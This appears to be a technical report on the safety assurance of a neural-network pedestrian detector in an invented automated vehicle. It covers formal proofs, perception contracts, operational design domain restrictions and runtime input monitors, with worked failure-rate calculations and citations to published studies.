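On a simulated highway, the verdicts agreed with test drives in all six combinations of network and condition. On a second road, they agreed in four of six. On that road, a network trained only in clear conditions had an average drift of 69% of the limit in full fog, but 101% at a blend of 0.41. In low sun, its average drift was 37% of the limit at full strength and 187% at a blend of 0.60, so a check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions.

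The car did leave its lane on every attempted lap in those two conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate strengths. But they drove the laps at full strength, where the calculated drift was within the limit, so something else must have contributed. Average drift is evidently an imperfect measure of whether the car stays in its lane. Blending a clear image with a foggy one also may not show what thinner fog looks like. The method is still useful for finding conditions worth a test drive.

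### Why proofs around sample images do not add up to the contract

Suppose a tool proved, for every image in the invented detector's test set, that the detector still finds the pedestrian after any small change to the pixels. The contract would remain unproved, because it covers all permitted images and the proofs cover only tiny regions around the test images. When a person takes one step, the pixels along their outline change by far more than the tools allow for, so a new image from the road will almost never fall inside a proved region.

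The share of test images with a proof is a test result. If the tool finds a proof for all 1,000 test images, engineers still have to infer from those 1,000 how the detector behaves on other images, and the sample is no larger than one of 1,000 passed encounters. Each proof also covers only a single image, whereas the vehicle fails when the detector misses several times in a row.

Such proofs are still useful. A counterexample shows developers a weakness that they can train against, and the share of images for which the proof succeeds helps them choose between two versions of a network, but neither gives them a failure rate on the road.

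### Perception contracts

Engineers can avoid defining a pedestrian in pixels by proving a guarantee about the rest of the vehicle. They calculate how large a perception error the controller can tolerate, then require the network to stay within that limit.

For the invented vehicle at 30 km/h, the braking values in the EU rules give a stopping distance of 7.85 m. Assume it brakes as soon as the reported distance to a person standing in its path is 10 m or less. It travels 0.83 m between consecutive images, so the person could be that much closer by the time the vehicle reacts. This leaves a margin of 10 − 7.85 − 0.83 ≈ 1.3 m for error in the reported distance. If the detector never overestimates the distance by more than this, the vehicle stops in time (ignoring the time the computer needs). Underestimates only make it brake early.

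This requirement is a simple perception contract, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* states the conditions for one formally. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, e the surroundings such as weather and light, h(x, e) the output of perception, and M(x) the set of outputs that the contract permits in state x. R is a set of safe states in which a suitable controller can keep the vehicle. The two conditions are:

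- Conformance: for all x in R and all e in the chosen surroundings, h(x, e) ∈ M(x).
- Correctness: for all x in R, the controller keeps the vehicle in R whichever output in M(x) it receives.

In the example, M(x) contains every reported distance up to 1.3 m above the true one. Correctness then depends on speeds and brakes, and engineers can prove it. Conformance is a claim about how the network behaves in all surroundings, so proving it faces the same obstacle as before. Researchers check it on recorded pairs of true states and network outputs. A missed pedestrian also violates conformance, because the detector then reports no distance.

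The paper uses the contract in reverse while the car is driving. The car's true state is unknown, so the method estimates all the states that could have produced the current output. It uses a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions, so repeated runs give a spread of estimates. The researchers trained the network on about 5,000 pairs from three hours of simulated driving. The method picks the riskiest state in the spread, such as the one closest to the car ahead, and the controller acts as if it were the true state. A theorem guarantees safety if the spread always contains the true state.

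The researchers tested this in 54 simulated scenarios of lane keeping and cruise control. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two ordinary networks for finding cars and lanes, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, all of them in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and those runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state had been outside the spread, so the theorem did not apply. The correction is a large improvement for a simple addition, but the proof depends on the spread containing the true state, which it did only 91.2% of the time on test data.

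### Deriving the weakest assumption

The 1.3 m requirement came from a calculation about one manoeuvre. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to derive such requirements automatically. The method splits an autonomous system into a perception part (the camera and its network) and a conventional part (the controller and the physical vehicle). It models the conventional part as a finite set of states with labelled steps between them, and first checks that this part is safe with perfect perception.

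The algorithm then adds an error state, which the model enters whenever it violates the safety property. It works backwards from the error state and marks every state from which perception can no longer prevent the error. Removing these states leaves all the sequences of network outputs that keep the system safe. This is the weakest assumption, meaning that the system is safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

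Using the weakest assumption that ensures safety avoids counting harmless patterns of misses as failures. Suppose the invented vehicle's detector has seven images of a person who is about to step out, and the tracker needs three detections in a row. Seven images allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns of hits and misses, and 47 of them contain three hits in a row. The weakest assumption is that one of those 47 patterns occurs. A simpler rule, "at most one miss in seven", would also be safe, but it permits only 8 patterns and would count the other 39 as failures.

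Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that taxis by camera. They consider it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the derived assumption, because the network is large and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model. Instead, they use the assumption to write test requirements and to monitor the network's outputs in operation. The monitor can't check the full assumption, which relates the outputs to the true state, because the vehicle doesn't know that state. A version that refers only to the outputs has to forbid more output sequences, including some harmless ones.

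### When to stop trying to prove

The guarantees of the invented vehicle can be sorted by what a tool could do with them.

| Guarantee | What engineers can establish |
|---|---|
| The tracker confirms a person after three detections in a row | Proof for all inputs |
| The vehicle stops in time if the distance error is at most 1.3 m | Proof, given correct values for speed and brakes |
| Small pixel changes to a given image do not hide the pedestrian | Proof for that image, if the network is small enough |
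| The detector finds a given pedestrian at every blend of a clear and a foggy view | Proof for that pair of views, if the network is small enough |
| The distance error is at most 1.3 m for every person the vehicle meets | Test evidence only |
| The vehicle has at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous misses per encounter | Test evidence only |

A proof is worth attempting if engineers can define the input set in numbers and that set contains everything the vehicle will meet under the assumptions. If they can't, no tool will help. If they can define only part of the set, they should ask how often the vehicle will meet an input from that part. A proof covering half of all encounters would halve the range of situations left to test, but a proof covering only images within a small distance of one photograph would leave that range unchanged.

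Where the input set is suitable, engineers should first search for counterexamples with methods that need little computation. Bensalem and colleagues start formal verification only once such searches find nothing more. If the verification tool runs out of time, engineers can divide the input set or use a smaller network, provided that the smaller network does not miss more pedestrians. They should set a time limit for these attempts in advance and treat anything unresolved by then as unproved. If the tool finds a counterexample that the camera could really produce, they need a better network, a restriction that excludes the input, or a check that catches the error.

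The engineers of the invented vehicle should not try to prove a guarantee about the detector's miss rate, because nobody can write down the set of inputs the proof would have to cover. Bensalem and colleagues recommend a statistical guarantee in such cases, stated as the probability of failure on a random demand. The engineers then have to lower that probability by narrowing the conditions in which the detector may act and catching its errors elsewhere in the vehicle.

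## Restricting the inputs the function may handle

The safety gained from an input restriction depends on how often the excluded conditions occur and how much worse the detector performs in them.

### What a restriction gains

Suppose 80% of the hypothetical vehicle's encounters happen in dry daylight, where it fails in 1 encounter out of 10,000. The other 20% happen at night or in heavy rain, where it fails in 1 out of 200. The average failure probability is

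0.8 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.2 × 5 × 10⁻³ = 1.08 × 10⁻³

The failure probability is 1.08 × 10⁻³ per encounter, which is 216 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the vehicle no longer drives at night or in heavy rain, the probability falls to 10⁻⁴, which is 20 times the target. At 2 encounters per hour, this restriction raises the average time between hazardous misses from about 460 hours to 5,000 hours, but the target is 100,000 hours.

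In general, if a condition makes up a share w of encounters and the failure probability in it is p, excluding it changes the average P to

(P − w × p) ÷ (1 − w)

In the invented example, night and heavy rain make up 20% of the encounters but account for 93% of the failures, so excluding them greatly lowers the failure rate. A rare condition has little effect on the average, even if the detector does very badly in it. In the BDD100K test by Herd and colleagues, leaving out all 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk would raise the detector's overall recall by only 0.04 percentage points, so the reason to exclude such fog is to protect the people in it.

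Further restrictions are unlikely to reduce the failure rate by the remaining factor of 20. If the engineers excluded another tenth of the encounters, that tenth would have to contain 95.5% of the remaining failures. If they excluded half, it would have to contain 97.5%, because the failures left over would be spread across fewer encounters. This can work only if nearly all the failures have a common cause that the vehicle can recognise in advance.

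The calculation also assumes that the vehicle still has 2 encounters per hour after the restriction. More people walk by day, so the number could be higher. If night and heavy rain made up 40% of the service hours but only 20% of the encounters, the remaining hours would have 2.7 encounters each. The hourly limit would then allow only 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter, and the vehicle would be at 27 times its target. The manufacturer would also lose 40% of its service hours, twice what one would estimate from the share of encounters.

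### Finding the conditions to exclude

Engineers first analyse the conditions the vehicle will meet and look for those that trigger errors. They choose which ones to exclude, write each exclusion as an assumption that can be tested, and test the detector again on the remaining conditions. If it still misses the safety target, they repeat the process or turn to other measures.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers this work in three consecutive clauses, on refining safety requirements to manage uncertainty, refining the definition of the input space, and restricting how often insufficient outputs occur. Mickle and Nelson explain in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (2025) that refinement is needed because the input space can be too complex for anyone to compute the probability of an error. In one of their examples, the original requirement limits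 how often per hour a network may miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row. Developers replace it with a testable requirement that no such double miss occurs in a set number of driving hours, and add a requirement that the pedestrians in the tests be diverse enough.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), a case study of automated valet parking, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance show how the analysis can produce numerical limits. They list the vehicle's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each one depends on. They then take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an event down into the events that can lead to it. They continue until they reach measurable conditions, which they list with units and limits, including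 light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres and speed in km/h.

Such an analysis finds only the causes that engineers think of, so they also need to study test failures. In the braking tests of *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. The researchers grouped the failures into classes instead of treating each miss as a separate defect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by what hides them (the surroundings, other people or both) and uses the braking distance at 30 km/h to separate people in the foreground from those further away. If the detector misses people in plain view a few metres ahead, limits on distance or occlusion won't prevent those misses.

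A condition is a good candidate for exclusion if the detector does much worse in it than elsewhere and the vehicle can both recognise it and avoid driving in it. Night often qualifies. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather* (2026) compared detection in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, and found it least stable at night. In one night scene, the detector found a nearby vehicle but missed several pedestrians and buses around it. The presence of children doesn't qualify, because no vehicle in a town can avoid them. Fog is harder to decide. *From Failure to Alignment* treated 50% fog as a plausible condition in service, so it counted failures in that fog as violations to be fixed. A manufacturer could still exclude fog, but the vehicle would then be out of service on foggy days.

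The limits can also come from data. Cheng et al. (2023) acknowledge in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* that the operational design domain often exists only implicitly, in the data that developers happened to collect. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) turn such data into an explicit boundary. Experts can often give a sensible range for one condition, but Christensen and colleagues consider the interactions between conditions, such as those that depend on the weather, almost impossible to define in advance.

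Their method treats each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are measurements such as rain and speed. Around each point it places a bell-shaped function, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the values α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two recorded points each contribute 0.5 and the others nothing, α(x) is 0.75. The condition belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on separate data so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. If a condition known to lie outside the domain scores too high, an algorithm narrows the functions that caused the high score.

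The boundary then follows the recorded data closely, including combinations of conditions that a simple list of ranges would get wrong. But the detector may still perform badly in some of the recorded conditions. To use the boundary to limit errors, engineers would have to mark the conditions with high failure rates as outside it.

### Writing the exclusion as a testable assumption

The restriction "no driving at night or in heavy rain" is too vague to test because it leaves drizzle and dusk unclassified. Under the limits in the valet parking study, "dry" could mean less than 0.25 cm of rain per hour, and "daylight" at least 107.5 lux. Everything else, including moderate rain, would then be excluded. The engineers would have to sort their test encounters by these limits and recalculate both failure rates.

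An assumption also needs a sensor, a measuring period and an allowance for error. For the invented vehicle, an assumption could be that the rain rate, averaged over one minute, is below 0.25 cm per hour. If the windscreen sensor can read 20% too low, the vehicle has to treat a reading of 0.2 cm per hour as the limit.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes between the operational design domain, a fairly high-level description of the world, and the network's actual inputs, such as pixels. This difference causes problems if testers select rainy images by human-assigned labels while the vehicle relies on its rain sensor. If the labels and the sensor disagree, testers measure the failure rate on a different set of situations from the one the vehicle will drive in. Herd and colleagues simulated such mix-ups by moving up to half of their detector's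 clear-day results into other conditions. Moving even a small number visibly raised the estimated recall for fog at dawn, for which they had only 22 real cases. The estimate for snowy nights, which was based on more data, changed less.

Researchers often leave out assumptions about perception. For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave to the assumptions concern sensing or perception, while 53.8% concern the mathematical models. One of the well-stated exceptions is a safety proof that holds as long as no more than k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. Li and colleagues recommend stating limits on noise, lost data, delay and detection rates, and showing how the guarantee changes as those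 limits tighten or loosen.

They also warn that the papers they chose probably under-represent perception, and that some assumptions may be missing only because of page limits. The survey therefore can't show what car makers write in their own safety cases. But the omission is easy to make. The proof that the invented vehicle stops in time depends on a distance error of at most 1.3 m, and a reader who sees the proof without that number could think it also covers the detector.

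### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example of the standard, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), by Richard Hawkins of the University of York. It covers a camera-based detector that has to find a stop sign in 95% of the images with one within 80 m. The 80 m limit is already a restriction, based on the vehicle's speed and brakes, because the vehicle doesn't yet need to respond to a sign further away.

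Hawkins describes the input space in two ways. The semantic description covers roads, weather and light, and the syntactic one covers image properties such as size and resolution. The clearest restriction is a step before the network that can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, so that the network's developers can assume usable images. The vehicle could enter a safe state when an image is rejected.

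Hawkins lists the conditions in the surroundings that the detector must handle: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of brightness, obscuration and damage. The data should represent every viable combination for every type of sign. If all were viable, there would be 1,728 combinations for each type and more than 74,000 across the 43 types, which exceeds the roughly 52,000 images in the data set. There were too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. They also tested difficult combinations that experts suggested, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

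They increased an artificial haze to find the detector's limit in fog. The detector kept the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. If a component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the standard requires its developers to report this to those responsible for the whole vehicle. The two groups could then agree that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. Hawkins mentions this as a possible next step, but the example ends after one round.

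The haze limit can't yet serve as an assumption, for two reasons. First, a haze level of 0.5 is a setting in image-processing software, and the vehicle would need the equivalent visibility in metres. Second, average precision doesn't give the probability of missing a stop sign altogether, so nobody can calculate from this test how much safety the limit would add.

### What to restrict

Engineers can restrict the journey, the state of the sensor, the objects in view or the numbers that enter the network. The limits in the table are invented.

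| What the restriction covers | Example | Cost in service | Can the vehicle observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, weather and speed | Daylight, at most light rain, up to 30 km/h | Whole hours or routes, many of them known in advance | Mostly, with a clock, map, speedometer, and light and rain sensors; fog is harder |
| Sensor condition | Clean lens, no strong glare | Short interruptions at unpredictable times | Partly, from the image |
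| Object size, distance and occlusion | People within 30 m who are at least half visible | None, because the vehicle keeps driving | Not for a person the detector has missed |
| Numerical range of the input | Mean image brightness between 40 and 220 out of 255 | Depends on how many images fall outside | Yes, exactly |

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) assigns a measurable signal to each of several difficult situations. It uses mean brightness for night, sharpness for motion blur, and the share of bright pixels together with contrast for glare, all of which a computer can calculate from any image. For small or distant pedestrians, it uses the height of the person's bounding box, and for people behind vehicles, it uses how close the two boxes are or how far they overlap. These box measurements work on labelled test images, but on the road a missed pedestrian has no box, so the vehicle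 can't tell that someone is too small or too well hidden.

A distance limit does no harm if it excludes only people the vehicle doesn't need to react to yet. The hypothetical vehicle brakes when a person is 10 m away, so its contract can safely leave out people beyond 30 m. A pixel limit is riskier, because a nearby child can look as small in the image as a distant adult. *Descriptor* (2026) reports that more than 35% of the people labelled in two driving data sets are 29 pixels tall or smaller, and that a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h must detect pedestrians from at least 50 m. At that distance, a child 1 m tall is 16.5 pixels high on one of the sensors. On that sensor, a 29-pixel minimum would exclude the child beyond about 28 m but include a 1.75 m adult up to almost 50 m.

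Numerical ranges, such as limits on image brightness, are the easiest restrictions to check but the least informative, because an image within those limits can still show a scene unlike anything in the training data.

### Restrictions that fit the test too well

Suppose the hypothetical detector misses 3 people in 30,000 dry-daylight encounters. One had an umbrella, one stood at a bus stop, and one was in front of a low sun. If the engineers exclude umbrellas, bus stops and low sun, perhaps 27,000 encounters remain, with no misses. But if these details had nothing to do with the misses, the failure probability is still 10⁻⁴, and another 27,000 such encounters would produce 2.7 misses on average.

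Engineers can find conditions to exclude for any set of failures, because every miss has some detail that most other encounters lack. They therefore have to explain why an excluded condition makes the detector fail, and test the exclusion on data they didn't use to choose it.

Software that learns restrictions from failures can make the same mistake. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined their limits with decision trees, which derive if-then rules from simulated drives. One published rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another, with the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rain does not exceed 1.84 cm per hour. In heavier rain at those speeds, the rules allow driving when visibility is at most 2,615 m and forbid it when visibility is better. Clearer air is unlikely to make an obstacle harder to detect, so these rules probably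 reflect which simulations happened to fail. They are useful hints about what to investigate, but a vehicle shouldn't follow them.

Separate limits for each condition can also miss dangerous combinations. A detector might work on dry nights and rainy days but fail on rainy nights, when headlights reflect off the road. Herd and colleagues therefore divide the domain into situations, each a combination of conditions with its own contract. Three yes-or-no conditions give 8 situations, but ten give 1,024, and most of those will have hardly any test data. Allowing only the situations with enough evidence is cautious, but it can make the function unavailable far more often than the known weaknesses alone would justify.

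### When the conditions change during a journey

A vehicle that sets off in dry daylight can still run into heavy rain. Suppose the hypothetical vehicle needs two minutes to reach a safe place to stop. At 2 encounters per hour, it has 0.067 encounters in that time. Each has a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous misses per rainstorm. If the vehicle is caught in heavy rain once every 10 hours, the rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than three times the limit for all driving. Handing control to a passenger who has been reading is no safer, because that person first has to understand the situation.

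The vehicle therefore has to react before it reaches the limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that detects an approaching limit and restricts what the vehicle does while it still performs safely. The invented vehicle could refuse trips when heavy rain is forecast and slow to 10 km/h at the first drops. From that speed, it would stop within about 1.3 m with the braking values used earlier.

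*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) limits the operational design domain to conditions in which the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, meaning one that brings it to a safe state. This rule could exclude a long tunnel with nowhere to pull over, even if the detector works perfectly there. The paper also describes an alternative by Colwell and colleagues, in which a vehicle with a degraded subsystem may keep driving within a smaller set of conditions. This would avoid many unnecessary stops when a shower starts mid-journey, but only if engineers have tested the vehicle in that reduced mode.

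### Pedestrians the vehicle will meet anyway

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes a vehicle's operational domain, the surroundings in which it actually travels, from its operational design domain, the part of those surroundings it is designed for. A restriction changes only the design domain. Excluding darkness works because the vehicle can stay in the depot when it is dark, but excluding half-hidden pedestrians does not, because nobody can keep them off the street.

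*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors are significantly more likely to miss people when any joint of the body is hidden, and do worst when the hidden joint is in the lower body, as with someone standing behind a parked car. They are also more likely to miss people whose legs are aligned, a common posture when waiting at a crossing. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave both groups out of the contract, because the same network would then get better test results.

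Suppose partly hidden people make up 5% of the hypothetical vehicle's dry-daylight encounters and 90% of its misses in those conditions. Excluding them lowers the measured failure probability from 10⁻⁴, which is 20 times the target, to about 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, which is about twice the target. The failure probability on the road is still 10⁻⁴, because the vehicle drives past the same people in the same way. The detector's contract no longer covers the risk to them, so the rest of the vehicle has to handle it, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

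The exclusion is acceptable if the vehicle's developers know about it and can protect partly hidden pedestrians in another way, such as using radar or driving more slowly beside parked cars. The detector's developers would have to report that it misses these pedestrians in 1.8 × 10⁻³ of encounters. If no other measure can make up for that, the vehicle must avoid streets where cars may park, which it can identify from its map.

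## Detecting inputs outside the restriction

A restriction is easy to keep to when a map or a clock is enough to check it, but harder when it excludes rain, fog or a dirty lens. An input monitor checks, while the vehicle is driving, whether the current input satisfies the contract's assumptions. If the monitor fails to detect heavy rain, the detector keeps working in conditions its contract doesn't cover, while a false report of rain makes the vehicle slow down or stop unnecessarily.

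### Measuring the condition itself

The most direct monitor compares a sensor reading, such as the rain rate, with a limit. Engineers can test it without the neural network, and the reason for an alarm is easy to understand.

Detecting rain above the limit takes time. The invented vehicle averages its rain readings over one minute and uses a lowered limit of 0.2 cm per hour because the sensor can read 20% too low. If rain of 1 cm per hour starts suddenly and the sensor shows 0.8, the average takes 15 seconds to reach the limit. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels 125 m in that time. A shorter average would react faster, but a splash from a passing truck could trigger a false detection.

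A direct monitor also covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. For example, rain and light sensors won't detect a smear on the lens on a dry, bright day.

The check can estimate how well the model will perform instead of giving a yes or no. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose feeding the measured conditions into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which conditional probabilities link one quantity to the next. It combines the weather and light with what engineers know about the training data and the model, and gives an expected performance and its variance. The vehicle could slow down if the expected performance is low or the variance is high. The result depends on the probabilities engineers enter, and they will have little data to base these on for rare conditions.

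### Comparing recent images with the training data

Other monitors look for anything unlike the training data, whatever the cause. SafeML, described in Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)*, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training set. For each input feature, it measures the distance between two cumulative curves, one for the training data and one for the recent batch. Each curve gives the share of values below any given level.

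For example, the monitor might use mean image brightness as the feature. If 30% of the training images have a brightness below 60, but 90% of the last 50 images do, the two cumulative distribution curves are 0.6 apart at 60. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the curves, so here it is at least 0.6. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold that engineers set during development.

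Fraunhofer IESE tried this on a person detector with ordinary photographs and artificially corrupted ones. The corrupted photographs were much further from the training data on every distance measure. This supports the principle, but engineers can't tell from it how many bad batches a given threshold would catch or how many good ones it would reject.

In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) counted both for a traffic-sign classifier. They replaced the fixed threshold with a curve that converts the distance into an uncertainty between 0 and 1. To fit the curve, they assembled batches with known shares of correctly and wrongly classified signs and recorded the distance for each batch. A vehicle could then apply a stricter uncertainty limit near a school than on an empty road.

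Distances between raw pixel values hardly separated clean images from corrupted ones, so the researchers instead used 100 values from the classifier's last layer, condensed to 11. This separated the images more clearly, but it made the monitor depend on the network it is supposed to check.

The classifier was right on 99.6% of clean validation images but only about 64% of the corrupted test set. The table shows how one of the distance measures, Cramér–von Mises, performed when the monitor rejected every batch with an uncertainty above 0.5. A batch of 50 signs counts as bad if the classifier misread more than half of them. The researchers had fitted the curve on images with artificial fog and frost.

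| Corruption in the test | Bad batches rejected | Bad batches missed | Good batches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in the fitting | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Two kinds of blur | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Each test had only eight bad batches, so the miss rate could be almost anything below one half. False alarms at least doubled when the corruption differed from the one used for fitting, which suggests a pattern.

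The test was also much easier than the task in a car. The monitor had to recognise batches in which the classifier was mostly wrong, whereas the hypothetical pedestrian detector fails in only 1 encounter out of 200 in heavy rain or at night, which is 50 times the rate in dry daylight. At 10 images per second, a car also needs five seconds to collect a batch of 50, and because consecutive images are almost identical, the batch contains far less information than 50 separate photographs of signs.

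### Rebuilding the image and watching the network

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it on images from inside the restriction, which it learns to rebuild well. A large reconstruction error (the difference between the original and rebuilt images) therefore suggests that the input is unfamiliar. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) presents ReverseVAE, an autoencoder-based monitor for inputs outside the training distribution. ReverseVAE can also change chosen visual attributes of an image, which gives developers more images for training and testing.

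Engineers often set the threshold so that a fixed share of familiar images, say 1%, exceeds it. At 36,000 images per hour, this causes 360 false alarms an hour unless the vehicle waits for several in a row. Reconstruction error also depends on how much detail an image contains, so it is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the scene is. A familiar street full of leaves and railings is hard to reconstruct, while fog smooths an image and can make it easier to reconstruct.

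Gauerhof's other monitor, FACER, checks activations, the intermediate values that the detector computes between the image and the boxes. A simple activation monitor would record the range of each value over the training data and raise an alarm when too many values fall outside their ranges, whereas FACER learns from examples to detect several types of noise that can distort the data. Such noise leaves traces throughout the network, but a pedestrian whom the detector overlooks in a clean image may leave none, because the activations then resemble those for an empty street.

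### Bounds that change with the situation

In 2019, Kläs and Sembach proposed the uncertainty wrapper, which surrounds the network with a second model that estimates how likely the network's current output is to be wrong. According to Farhad and colleagues, the wrapper separates three sources of error: the network's general performance, the quality of the current input, and scope compliance, meaning whether the network is being used where its developers intended.

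For input quality, the wrapper sorts test cases into groups by measurable factors such as rain, light and dirt on the lens, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in each group. Suppose the detector missed 3 people in 30,000 encounters with a clean lens in dry daylight. The measured error rate is 0.01%, and the upper bound with 95% confidence is 0.026%. With a low sun ahead, it missed 5 in 1,000, so the bound is about 1%. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current readings and reports that group's bound.

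It then has to allow for the chance that the vehicle has left its scope altogether. If that chance is 1% and the wrapper treats every output outside the scope as wrong, the overall bound in dry daylight is

1 − (1 − 2.6 × 10⁻⁴) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0103

Almost all of this figure comes from doubt about whether the vehicle is within scope. More test data for dry daylight would barely change it, whereas a better check that the vehicle is in dry daylight could lower it a great deal. A wrapper is attractive because it produces a probability, which engineers can use in a calculation, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction error is not a probability. But the bound holds only if the encounters in each group resemble those the vehicle will meet under the same readings.

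### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Most of these monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should be judged instead by how many wrong outputs it discards. A network often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly, and it also makes mistakes on inputs that look just like its training data. In their experiments, monitors that scored very well at detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor with the best score was not reliably the best at catching errors.

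The invented vehicle shows how much the two can differ. The table divides one million encounters according to the failure rates used so far, assuming that the vehicle drives in all conditions.

| | Pedestrian detected in time | Hazardous miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight (inside the restriction) | 799,920 | 80 |
| Night or heavy rain (outside) | 199,000 | 1,000 |

A perfect monitor of the restriction would reject all 200,000 encounters in the second row. This would prevent 1,000 of the 1,080 hazardous misses, but 99.5% of the rejected encounters would have had no hazardous miss even without the monitor. The other 80 misses happen on inputs that satisfy every assumption, so checks on the detector's output would have to catch them.

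Guérin and colleagues' objection is strongest against developers who report only how well a monitor tells unfamiliar images from familiar ones. An input monitor is still useful because the failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for dry daylight is valid only in dry daylight, and the vehicle needs a way to establish that it is in those conditions. Engineers then need to know what share of encounters outside those conditions the monitor lets through, and the failure probability in the ones it lets through.

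### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin et al., 2022) proposes three measures for comparing monitors of any kind. Safety gain is the harm prevented by adding the monitor to the vehicle. Residual hazard is the harm that remains with the monitor in place, beyond what would occur if the vehicle made no dangerous errors. Availability cost is the useful service the vehicle loses because of the monitor's alarms. To calculate these measures, engineers must first decide how to score harm and service.

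For the invented vehicle, harm can be the number of hazardous misses and service the number of encounters the vehicle drives through, both per million encounters in the table. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of the encounters outside the restriction. Of the 200,000 at night or in heavy rain, it rejects 196,000 and lets 4,000 through, in which the detector fails 20 times. If the vehicle is safe in every encounter that the monitor rejects, the measures are:

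- Safety gain: 1,080 − 100 = 980 hazardous misses prevented.
- Residual hazard: 80 + 20 = 100 hazardous misses.
- Availability cost: 196,000 encounters, before any false alarms.

The vehicle gives up 200 encounters for every hazardous miss it avoids, a trade-off that a single accuracy score for the monitor would not have shown. The manufacturer has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

### How much leaks through

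The vehicle's target applies to the encounters in which the detector actually acts, and these number 804,000 out of the million. The failure probability per attempted encounter is

(0.8 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.004 × 5 × 10⁻³) ÷ 0.804 ≈ 1.24 × 10⁻⁴

where 0.004 is the 2% of outside encounters that the monitor misses, multiplied by their 20% share.

With a perfect monitor, the failure rate would have been 10⁻⁴. The encounters that the actual monitor misses raise it by about a quarter, to 25 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They are only 0.5% of the encounters attempted but cause a fifth of the failures.

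Improving the detector in dry daylight can't make up for this. Even if it never failed there, the outside encounters that the monitor lets through would cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous misses per attempted encounter, five times the target. The monitor would have to let through no more than 0.4% of outside encounters to bring these misses down to the target, and at 0.4% any additional misses in dry daylight would push the total over it.

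The calculation also assumes that the missed encounters are typical of night and heavy rain, but they may be milder or worse. If the monitor mostly misses rain just above the limit, where the detector might fail in only 1 encounter out of 2,000, the overall figure would rise to only about 1.02 × 10⁻⁴. The missed encounters could be worse than typical if, for instance, the monitor uses the same camera as the detector and glare disables both. If the detector fails in 1 out of 20 of them, the overall figure is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 70 times the target. Testers should therefore measure the detector's failure rate on the encounters the monitor missed, rather than use the average for the whole excluded condition.

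The 2% figure is also hard to establish. If testers present 100 rainy or dark encounters and the monitor misses two, the true miss rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, which would make the failure probability about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. A hundred encounters in the same storm would be even weaker evidence, because the monitor may make the same mistake throughout the storm.

### The cost of false alarms

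False alarms don't appear in the leakage sum, but they reduce the vehicle's service and can make it brake for no reason.

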